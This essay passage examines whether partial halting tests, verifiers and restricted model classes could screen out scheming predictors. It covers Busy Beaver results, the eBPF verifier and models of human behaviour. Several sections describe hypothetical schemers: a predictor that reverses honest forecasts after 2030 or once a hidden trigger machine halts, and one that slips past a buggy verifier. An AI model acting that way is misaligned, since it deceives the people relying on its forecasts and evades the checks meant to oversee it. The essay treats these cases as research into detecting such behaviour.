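Hamkins and Miasnikov prove in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013, first published in 2006) that one quick test settles halting for almost all machines of a common type. These machines have n states, a separate halt state and a tape with a left end. If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation stops, but this does not count as halting. The test runs a machine on a blank tape for at most n steps. If the machine halts or its head falls off before the machine enters any state twice, the test reports which happened.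 Otherwise it returns "unknown". The share of machines with an "unknown" result approaches zero as n grows.

The reason is that a random machine with many states almost always enters a new state at each of its first steps. The rule for a new state doesn't depend on the earlier steps, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. It therefore follows a random walk, which on a one-way tape eventually falls off the end with probability 1. Half of all machines fall off on the first step, but that share grows slowly with further steps. By a rough calculation, the test settles about 85% of machines with 1,000 states and 99% of machines with nearly 50 million.

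So the test succeeds because almost every machine crashes before doing anything. Hamkins and Miasnikov also show that machines returning an answer on all but finitely many inputs are a vanishing share of all machines. The theorem would therefore still hold if every working predictor, honest or scheming, were in the "unknown" part.

The result also depends on the type of machine. If the tape is infinite in both directions, the head can't fall off and the proof fails. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, still described that case as open. A much weaker test still works there. It looks for machines with no rule that leads to the halt state, which never halt and make up about 13.5% of machines with many states. The way programs are counted also matters. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that if a C++ text with a syntax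 error counts as a program that computes nothing, almost all C++ programs are trivial, because far more texts contain errors than don't.

### Efficient universal languages

One can avoid this by choosing a language that doesn't waste its short texts. A language is *optimal* if anything that a program in another language prints also has a program in the optimal language that is at most a fixed number of bits longer. (The number may depend on the other language.) In an optimal language, as Bienvenu and colleagues prove, no test for halting has an error rate that goes to zero as programs get longer, if a missing answer counts as an error. Lynch, and later Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, had proved similar results under more restrictive conditions. The newer proof is short:

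1. Let Hₙ be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knows Hₙ can run all these programs in parallel until Hₙ of them have halted. The rest never will.
2. That person can now list everything these programs print and find a string that none of them prints. If Hₙ had a description much shorter than n bits, this procedure would itself be a short program for that string. So describing Hₙ takes about n bits.
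3. Suppose that a test errs on at most one program in 2ᵈ. The number of its "halts" answers then differs from Hₙ by at most about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and it takes only n − d bits to write down the correction.
4. The test, the number d and the correction together describe Hₙ. Since the correction is d bits too short, the test's own text has to supply most of those bits. So d can't be much larger than the length of the test.

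Letting the test toss coins doesn't help.

This rules out an error rate of zero, but for a test with a megabyte of code, the rate could still be as low as one in 2^8,000,000. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that there is a fixed error rate that every test meets or exceeds at infinitely many program lengths. But their proof uses lengths whose binary digits begin with the test's own text, so for the megabyte test these programs would be about 2^8,000,000 bits long. For any error rate above zero, there is also a test that errs no more often than that at infinitely many lengths.

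Exclusion requires a test that never gives a wrong answer, and the limit on such tests is firmer. Suppose that, for every other language, a program that always halts can translate it into this one while adding only a fixed amount to a program's length. Then, at every large enough length, each such test leaves at least a fixed share of programs "unknown", and this share is the same for all such tests. To see why, take for each string x a program that searches for another program that prints x and is less than half as long as x, and halts if it finds one.

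- A correct "halts" is possible only if x is highly compressible, and very few strings are.
- The test can correctly answer "never halts" for only finitely many strings. Otherwise a short program could look for a very long string with that verdict and print it, and the string would have a short program after all.

The test therefore answers "unknown" for almost every x. If the search program is c bits longer than x, these programs make up at least about 2⁻ᶜ of all programs, or about one in a million when c = 20. Nobody has shown that the share is large in any practical language. In some contrived optimal languages, a test that never errs can make it arbitrarily small at infinitely many program lengths.

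Counting programs this way is closer to a simplicity prior than counting machines by their states is. In such a language, a prefix of c bits can mark the rest of the text as a program in another language. That other language's programs therefore make up at least 2⁻ᶜ of the total, however long the texts get, and have a similar share of the prior's weight. Counting by states guarantees no such share, so machines that crash immediately can make up nearly all of the count.

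These theorems concern long programs, whereas a simplicity prior gives most of its weight to short ones, so the match isn't exact. For any share ε, finitely many programs hold all but ε of the prior's weight. A table with the right answer for each of them would leave only ε of the weight unsettled. No program can compute such a table for every ε, since that would solve the halting problem, but people can try to build the first few tables by hand, as they have for the smallest Turing machines.

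### The five-state census

The *Busy Beaver* problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is to find the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before it halts, starting on a blank two-symbol tape that is infinite in both directions. Anyone who knows this number for a given n can determine whether any n-state machine halts from a blank tape, because a machine that runs longer will never stop. However, finding the number requires first determining which of those machines halt.

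*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows that the value for five states is 47,176,870 steps. There are about 16.7 trillion possible rule tables, so specifying one takes about 44 bits. Many differ only in the names of their states or in rules that the machine never uses. To avoid these duplicates, the enumeration starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it needs a missing rule, and then tries each way of filling it in. This left 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt.

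A series of programs then tried to determine whether each machine halts. Each program could answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and it passed the unknown machines to the next program.

| Method | Machines settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short simulation and loop detection | 175,373,810 | 96.69% |
| Closed sets based on short runs of symbols | 6,005,142 | 3.31% |
| Closed sets based on repeated words | 6,577 | 0.004% |
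| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Closed sets found in advance and then checked | 40 | Under 0.0001% |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | Under 0.0001% |
| Individual proofs | 13 | Under 0.0001% |

Loop detection looks for a machine that repeats the same situation forever, either in place or further along the tape. The closed-set methods work for machines that never repeat themselves exactly. They look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. Finding such a set proves that the machine never halts. The set may contain situations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much simpler to describe than the machine's history.

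All these methods failed on thirteen machines, or one in 14 million. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. Another, Skelet #17, needed its own paper, Chris Xu's *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (2024), and a formal proof of almost 7,000 lines.

Blanchard and colleagues ran both the enumeration and the checks inside Coq, a program that verifies proofs. A reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only the 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. An earlier program, published by Georgi Georgiev in 2003, left only 43 machines unsettled, but it consisted of about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and others found its results hard to confirm. According to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, a translation made largely with Claude provided a second computer-checked proof of the theorem, in Lean, in July 2026.

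The census shows that a problem that is undecidable in general can still be settled for every program up to some size, and that a few methods can leave only a very small fraction of programs undecided. But contributors developed the methods over years while studying the machines that remained, so the final figures don't show how well a test fixed in advance would do on new programs. The easy cases are also easy because most small machines do very little. The census includes machines regardless of whether they can predict anything, whereas a learner's search keeps only programs that fit complicated data.

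### Six states

No four-state machine needed an individual proof, but thirteen five-state machines did. With six states, there are about 33 billion machines to settle, and the methods have run into open problems in number theory.

The number of unsettled machines has fallen quickly, from 1,458,704 in May 2023, according to BusyBeaverWiki, to about 1,214 when Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper, after some 2,000 individual proofs. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 unsettled machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once, and 1,303 otherwise. That is about one machine in 25 million. The formal proof for the settled machines is still incomplete.

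AI accounts for part of the recent progress. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for August reports that the contributor mxdys used a language model that month to produce proofs for 20 machines, 18 of which were still under review. The model also produced 32 other formal proofs and helped find settings that let existing methods settle ten more machines. In September the count fell from 999 to 797, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for that month names AI solvers as a large factor.

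Some of the remaining machines may stay unsettled for much longer. The best known is Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and so on, in which each even number n is followed by 3n/2 and each odd n by (3n − 1)/2. Antihydra halts if and only if the count of odd numbers so far ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. If odd and even numbers appear as randomly as they seem to, the chance of this is less than one in 10^224,000,000. But by the end of October 2026, nobody had proved that it never happens. The problem resembles the question of whether the Collatz procedure always reaches 1.

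Google DeepMind has automated the translation of a machine's halting question into a problem about numbers. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a program looks for patterns in a machine's tape, a Gemini model then guesses arithmetic rules that would explain them, and an agent proves the rules in Lean. For each of eleven six-state machines with no published analysis, the system proved that the machine halts if and only if a Collatz-like sequence reaches a certain kind of value. Nobody yet knows whether any of these sequences does. A partial test could report such a result as a fourth kind of answer, "safe if this conjecture is true", which is more useful than "unknown" when there are strong reasons to believe the conjecture.

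Antihydra can also serve as a trigger. A predictor can simulate it one step further each day and flip f's honest forecasts once it has halted. Antihydra's rule table fits into 56 bits, so the predictor needs little more than f and a Turing machine simulator. The predictor will almost certainly stay honest forever, but a test that requires a proof has to return "unknown". The learner loses nothing by rejecting the predictor, because f itself is still available. The hard machines would be a problem for weak coverage only if some useful function had no program that a test could settle, and the census provides no evidence about that.

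For somewhat larger machines, the usual axioms of mathematics can't always settle whether a machine halts. A Turing machine can search for a contradiction in set theory, as the predictor v does for arithmetic. If set theory is consistent, the search never ends, but set theory can't prove this. Blanchard and colleagues cite such a machine with 748 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki, work with GPT-6 Astra had produced one with 256 states by the end of September 2026, and a formal verification was in progress. The rule table of a 256-state machine takes about 5,100 bits, less than a page of text, so a test that relies on these axioms has to answer "unknown" for some quite short programs.

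Testing for scheming would also be harder than deciding whether a program halts on a blank tape, because a predictor has to be honest on every possible history. The closed-set method could treat a forbidden output as the halt state, but only if forbidden outputs can be checked against a list, and nobody has such a list for false forecasts.

### The eBPF verifier

One partial test already decides which programs may run on a very large number of computers. Linux lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into its kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so an error there could crash the machine or expose its memory. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a *verifier* has to prove it safe. The verifier has to find the proof itself, whereas the recipient of proof-carrying code is given one. If the verifier can't find a proof, it rejects the program.

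*SafeBPF* (2024) describes the verifier's two passes. The first rejects programs with unbounded loops, unreachable instructions or jumps outside the program. It also rejects programs longer than 4,096 instructions for ordinary users or a million for privileged ones. The second follows the program's possible paths and tracks what kind of value each register holds. If a program adds two memory addresses, for example, the verifier treats the result as an ordinary number and rejects any later attempt to use it as an address.

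These rules also reject safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to three popular eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, to satisfy the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to break up a large program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits. The developers of another program, BMC, had to split it into seven parts that call one another, and had to limit the size of the data it handles. In Cilium, developers wrote part of a program in assembly language to prevent a compiler optimisation that made the verifier reject it.

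Most of these changes kept the program's function but made its text longer or more awkward, as weak coverage allows. BMC's limit on data size is an exception, because it keeps the program from doing everything it was meant to do. The 72 cases don't show what share of safe programs the verifier rejects, since the study looked only at changes that developers made because of the verifier. It left out programs that passed at the first attempt and programs that developers abandoned.

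Rewriting a rejected program takes some skill. In an example from *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), a correct program reads a number, adds one and keeps the last bit. When a programmer compiles it without optimisation, the verifier rejects it for an invalid memory access. The error message points to the instruction that needed a proof, but the program lost the proof at an earlier instruction, which the programmer has to find. A learner's search would face the same difficulty, because it could discard a rejected hypothesis, but the rejection alone wouldn't lead it to an equivalent program that passes.

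The verifier doesn't guarantee that a program's output is true, and even its guarantee about memory access depends on its own code being correct. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that any logical error in the verifier can let unsafe or malicious programs through, and that its size and frequent changes make such errors hard to avoid. To save time, the verifier skips paths it classifies as redundant, and a mistake in that step can leave dangerous behaviour unexamined. Even a few such errors could matter for a learner. If it searches billions of programs and keeps the best predictors that pass, it may select a schemer that predicts well enough and passes only because of a bug.

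## How much computing power human data demands

A weaker hypothesis class is generally easier to check, so a designer has reason to keep it as weak as the data allow. Ten-day tables may predict rain well enough in some climates. But the learners that cause the most concern predict people, who can do things that seem to require arbitrary programs to predict.

### A person with pencil and paper

Turing designed his machines in 1936 as a model of a person calculating by hand, who looks at a few symbols at a time and follows fixed rules. A patient person with enough paper can therefore carry out any program. This suggests an argument that no restricted class can cover human data:

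1. For any program a and input i, someone could work through a on i by hand and write down the result.
2. A predictor that covers all human records has to predict that result.
3. It therefore has to be able to run every program.
4. A predictor that can run every program doesn't always halt, so it can't belong to a language in which every program does.

The third step does not account for time. To predict what the person writes in the nth second, a predictor only has to run program a for as many steps as a person can complete in n seconds. A Loop program can do that, because the limit is known before the loop starts. It can't determine what the person would write given unlimited time, but no program can do that for every a.

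Predicting human records therefore requires time-limited simulation of arbitrary programs, but not a fully general language. That is still enough to let scheming programs back into the hypothesis class, because a predictor that can follow a person through any written procedure works as an interpreter. Suppose that a hypothesis may supply an opening text for the predictor to continue, like a language model's prompt. If the text describes a forecaster who follows f until 2030 and reverses every forecast afterwards, the predictor and the text together compute g.

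### What a lookup table leaves out

Nobody has ever produced an unlimited record. Someone who wrote one symbol a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would leave about 2.5 billion symbols, which a lookup table could store. Any hypothesis class that can express lookup tables therefore contains an explanation for every finite record.

But a table of past behaviour doesn't predict new behaviour. Suppose someone multiplies pairs of three-digit numbers, chosen at random. There are 810,000 such problems, so after 1,000 of them a table of past answers gives the answers to only about 0.1% of those to come, while the schoolbook method solves them all. The table also soon becomes longer than the method. Each answer takes about 20 bits to write down, so after about 250 problems the table is as long as a method that takes 5,000 bits to describe, and it keeps growing.

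The useful question is therefore how well a restricted class compresses human records and predicts new cases. Researchers have measured this for people's choices in experiments and for written text.

### Choices in the laboratory

A *recurrent neural network* carries a few numbers from one trial to the next as its memory. After each trial, it updates them by a fixed rule and converts them into probabilities for the next choice. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) asked how many numbers this memory needs. In the animal experiments, monkeys, rats and mice chose between two actions whose rewards changed without warning. Networks with one to four units predicted held-out choices better than more than 30 standard psychological models, and larger networks did no better.

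Human choices required larger networks. In three tasks with 918 to 1,961 participants each, networks with 5 to 20 units fitted best, and networks with 50 units gave similar results. Each participant made only 150 to 200 choices, too few to train a network from scratch. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one large network on all participants' choices, then trained each small network to reproduce the large network's probabilities for a single person. So the small networks can represent the behaviour, but they learned it from the large network.

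The time needed to check a network rises steeply with its size. If each unit stores a 32-bit number, a one-unit network has at most 2³² states. With two actions and two outcomes per trial, each state has four transitions, and a computer that checks a billion transitions a second could check them all in 17 seconds. A two-unit network would take about 2,300 years. The networks that fit human data best are far too large to check exhaustively, though their regular structure may allow faster methods.

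Short programs are easier to read than network weights. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write and repeatedly revise programs that predict choices in a reward-learning task. For each of three species, the programs beat the best existing psychological models. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) report that such searches still fell short of neural networks, and that their improved search mostly closes the gap. The improved search's programs must keep their memory in a fixed-size array, a restriction that a simple check can enforce.

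Each program's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices that subjects actually made. The table compares the best-fitting programs with the best handcrafted model and with a recurrent network, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Compared with handcrafted model | Compared with recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing among four options | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats choosing between two ports | +0.50 | No significant difference |
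| Flies choosing between two odours | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys choosing among three images | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats in a two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

The programs did significantly worse than the network only on the human data. The gap was only 0.9 points, but if the program gave each human choice a probability of 60% and the network gave it 60.9%, the network would gain 20 bits of evidence over the program in about 930 choices. A learner that admitted only the program to its hypothesis class would make slightly worse forecasts forever.

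The best-fitting programs are also long and repetitive. They scored almost 13 times as high as the handcrafted models on a standard measure of how much effort code takes to understand. Kasenberg and colleagues then searched for simpler versions. Versions that had to keep 90% of the improvement over the handcrafted models scored 30% as high as the best-fitting programs, and those that had to keep only half of it scored about 10% as high. The programs in this second group were simpler than the handcrafted models, and most still predicted better.

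The programs discovered for humans replace the estimate of a chosen option with the latest reward, while the estimates for the other options drift towards a recent average. This was a surprise, because standard theories hold that people adjust their estimate a little after each reward. The discovered rule implies that older rewards encourage people to switch, and a new analysis of the data confirmed this. Even so, Kasenberg and colleagues warn that a program that fits well may not work the way the brain does.

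Networks with a fixed memory also do well across a wider range of experiments. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) trained a separate recurrent network for each of 23 tasks with distinct options. On held-out human data, the networks beat random guessing in every task, by 37.6 percentage points on average. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, and each network covers only its own task. To predict many experiments with one model, researchers have used far larger systems, such as the fine-tuned language models in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026).

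### Games and routines

Games against an opponent are a little closer to strategic behaviour. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) applied program search to 129,087 choices by 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. The best programs predicted the human moves about as well as a recurrent network.

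The simplest program that fitted the human data nearly as well as any has two main parts. One keeps a running value for each move, given both players' last moves. The other counts how often the opponent has played each move and uses the counts to predict the next one. The program doesn't account for the possibility that the opponent is modelling the player in return. The comparable program for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracks how the opponent's next move depends on the previous one. This difference is consistent with the results of the games, in which people did no better than chance against the three hardest fixed-strategy opponents. But the human program describes average play, and Wang and colleagues expect experts to model their opponents in more depth.

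Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built something close to a small working version of Solomonoff's learner in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. A language model receives a record of someone's actions and writes many short Python programs that might explain them. Each program predicts one next action, which gets most of the probability, and the other actions share the rest to allow for noise. The forecast is a Bayesian mixture of the best programs.

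In a test on human behaviour, ten participants acted out ten scripts in a small grid world, such as patrolling or moving coloured blocks, for 30 moves each. Another 25 people watched recordings and predicted the next move. The system was about as accurate as these observers, and more accurate than three other automated methods. It did best on mechanical routines like "move up if possible, otherwise down". People were much better than the system at predicting scripts with a purpose, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner.

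Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to take the form of a *finite-state machine*, which is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. This kind of restriction makes checking easier. The strictest version did as well as the others for scripted software agents, but a looser version that named the states and left the rest of the code open did better for human players. In a simulated household where AI agents did chores with only a partial view of their surroundings, the strict version did significantly worse than open-ended code.

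All these experiments suit simple models. Most offer a handful of actions and an immediate result, and nobody gains by misleading the experimenter. In the grid world, the participants were following a script. Ji-An and colleagues say that a small memory is expected for such simple animal tasks, and they attribute the larger human figures partly to more complex tasks. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* that people learn algorithmically rich rules from very little data, while models that learn programs get worse quickly as the programs become more complex. A model's good fit to button presses is therefore weak evidence that it can predict how someone will negotiate a contract, or what they will conclude after a year of thinking in a sealed room.

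### Predicting text

Written text covers far more of human life, and how well a program predicts it is easy to measure. If a predictor gives the next byte a probability p, that byte can be stored in log₂(1/p) bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. Without any prediction, a byte takes 8 bits.

The simplest restricted predictor of text is the *n-gram model*, which predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, much as the ten-day table predicts rain. Finite-state machines are strictly more expressive, as *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) notes, because their state can preserve something from any distance back. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, compares a range of methods on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia:

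| System | Method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | Finds repeated strings | 2.92 |
| xz | Finds repeated strings | 1.99 |
| PAQ8px | Blends hundreds of models of the recent context | About 1.27 |
| CMIX | Blends over 2,000 such models with recurrent networks | About 1.17 |
| ts_zip | Language model with 169 million parameters | About 1.11 |
| Nacrith | Language model with 135 million parameters, plus n-grams | 0.94 |

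None of the better systems is a pure context model, since even PAQ8px uses neural networks for blending. PPM, an older method that relies on context statistics alone, needs about 2 bits per byte for English text, more than twice as many as Nacrith.

This comparison leaves out the length of the predictor, which a simplicity prior would count. Nacrith's compressed file is about 3 megabytes smaller than CMIX's, but its language model is about 500 megabytes, five times the size of the original text. For this one file, the language model is a much worse explanation. Its size is justified only if the same weights also predict a great deal of other text. On a gigabyte of Wikipedia, CMIX improves to about 0.86 bits, while a language model with 70 billion parameters reaches 0.66 with 140 gigabytes of weights.

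The advantage of those weights is clearer on new, short texts. CMIX compresses a 152-kilobyte file to 1.63 bits per byte and Nacrith compresses it to 0.92, because Nacrith's model is already trained while CMIX has to learn from the file itself. However, the file is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which was very likely in the model's training data.

A much larger table doesn't close the gap either. *Infini-gram* (Liu and Min, 2024) describes the nearest thing to a lookup table of human writing, an index of 5 trillion tokens. To predict the next token, the system finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that occurs in the index and counts what followed. Its top prediction was right 47% of the time. The table can't replace neural language models, but combining the two greatly improved the models' predictions, so the table contains information the models lacked.

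Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, examined how the gap depends on context length. They trained *tree-grams*, which merge neighbouring tokens step by step in a fixed tree and have separate settings for context length and model capacity. On simple synthetic stories, tree-grams came close to the best achievable predictions for contexts of up to about eight tokens. Simple counts, the infini-gram method and weighted finite-state machines all did worse. With longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested, deep transformers of the same size overtook the tree-grams. Das and colleagues point out that the difference could reflect how well people know how to train each design.

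Other finite-state results are consistent with this. A *hidden Markov model* is a finite-state machine that moves between states at random. In *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), adding neural components to such models improved their predictions at every size tested, and a transformer layer helped more than a linear one.

More context keeps improving prediction well beyond a few dozen tokens. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model whose loss falls from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language, as it reads a million bytes of Wikipedia. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates the losses of several language models to unlimited context, which gives 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character for web text and 1.20 for poetry.

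The transformers that win these comparisons also belong to a restricted class. Nacrith's language model reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time, from a vocabulary of 49,152, and does a fixed amount of computation for each token. An n-gram table could replace it, but would need about 10⁹⁶⁰⁸ rows. The network compresses that table into 500 megabytes, which makes it useful but also hard to verify. Predicting ordinary text well therefore seems to require models far too large to check exhaustively, but not a general programming language.

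Average loss is also a poor measure of how well a model handles the rare passages on which the universality argument depends. Suppose a megabyte of prose contains one 20-digit product that the writer worked out by hand. A model that can't multiply and guesses each digit loses about 66 bits on it, out of a total loss of roughly 940,000 bits for the whole text. It could miss every such product and still rank near the top of the table. The same is true of rare decisions that require strategic thought.

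### Models of agents and agents

Predicting strategic thought means representing goals, which makes it harder to keep out programs that have goals of their own. A program that predicts a chess player might search for the move with the highest value for the player and forecast that move, whether or not the forecast suits anyone. A schemer might also run a search, but over its own possible forecasts, and return the one whose consequences best serve its aim.

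A ban on code that compares values would exclude both. It would also exclude the rock-paper-scissors program, which is accurate partly because of its table of values. The ban wouldn't keep planning out, either. The recurrent network predicts the same players about as well, and none of its code refers to values or opponents, although its weights might encode them.

Behaviour on the existing record doesn't settle the matter either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for an agent that chooses the best action according to its internal model of the world. In their example, an AI picks one of two treatments, A or B, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two internal models that agree on everything anyone has observed, including that A succeeds in 60% of cases and B in 40%. If the patients also take a drug that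 fixes their blood pressure at a certain level, the success rates are 80% for A and 20% for B under one model, but 40% for A and 80% for B under the other. An observer who has seen only the earlier choices can't tell which treatment the AI will now pick. The paper also shows that in other cases an observer can use the record to rule out some choices, mainly when the new conditions were already common in the old data.

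Restricting what planners may choose between would be a better rule than banning them. A program could contain any number of planners as long as none of them ranks the program's own forecasts. In a suitably restricted language, a type checker might enforce this by keeping simulated choices separate from outputs.

The same program can be benign for one stream of data and scheming for another, so no test that looks only at the program's text can classify it correctly for both. Suppose a weather service's forecaster intends to mislead the public from 2030 onwards. An honest program for predicting the service's bulletins would simulate the forecaster, rank the possible bulletins by what they would achieve, and output the top one. The same program, used unchanged to predict the rain itself, would do well until 2030 and then give false forecasts because they serve the simulated forecaster's plan.

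Specifying in the test what the data describe would help with rainfall data. The designer could forbid simulated people's decisions from influencing a weather forecast and accept the small loss in accuracy. For human data, the same rule would exclude what the forecast is about, because elections, prices and traffic all depend on what people decide, as does the answer from the sealed room. An honest forecast of any of these has to let simulated decisions affect the output, which is also how a scheming hypothesis would influence it.
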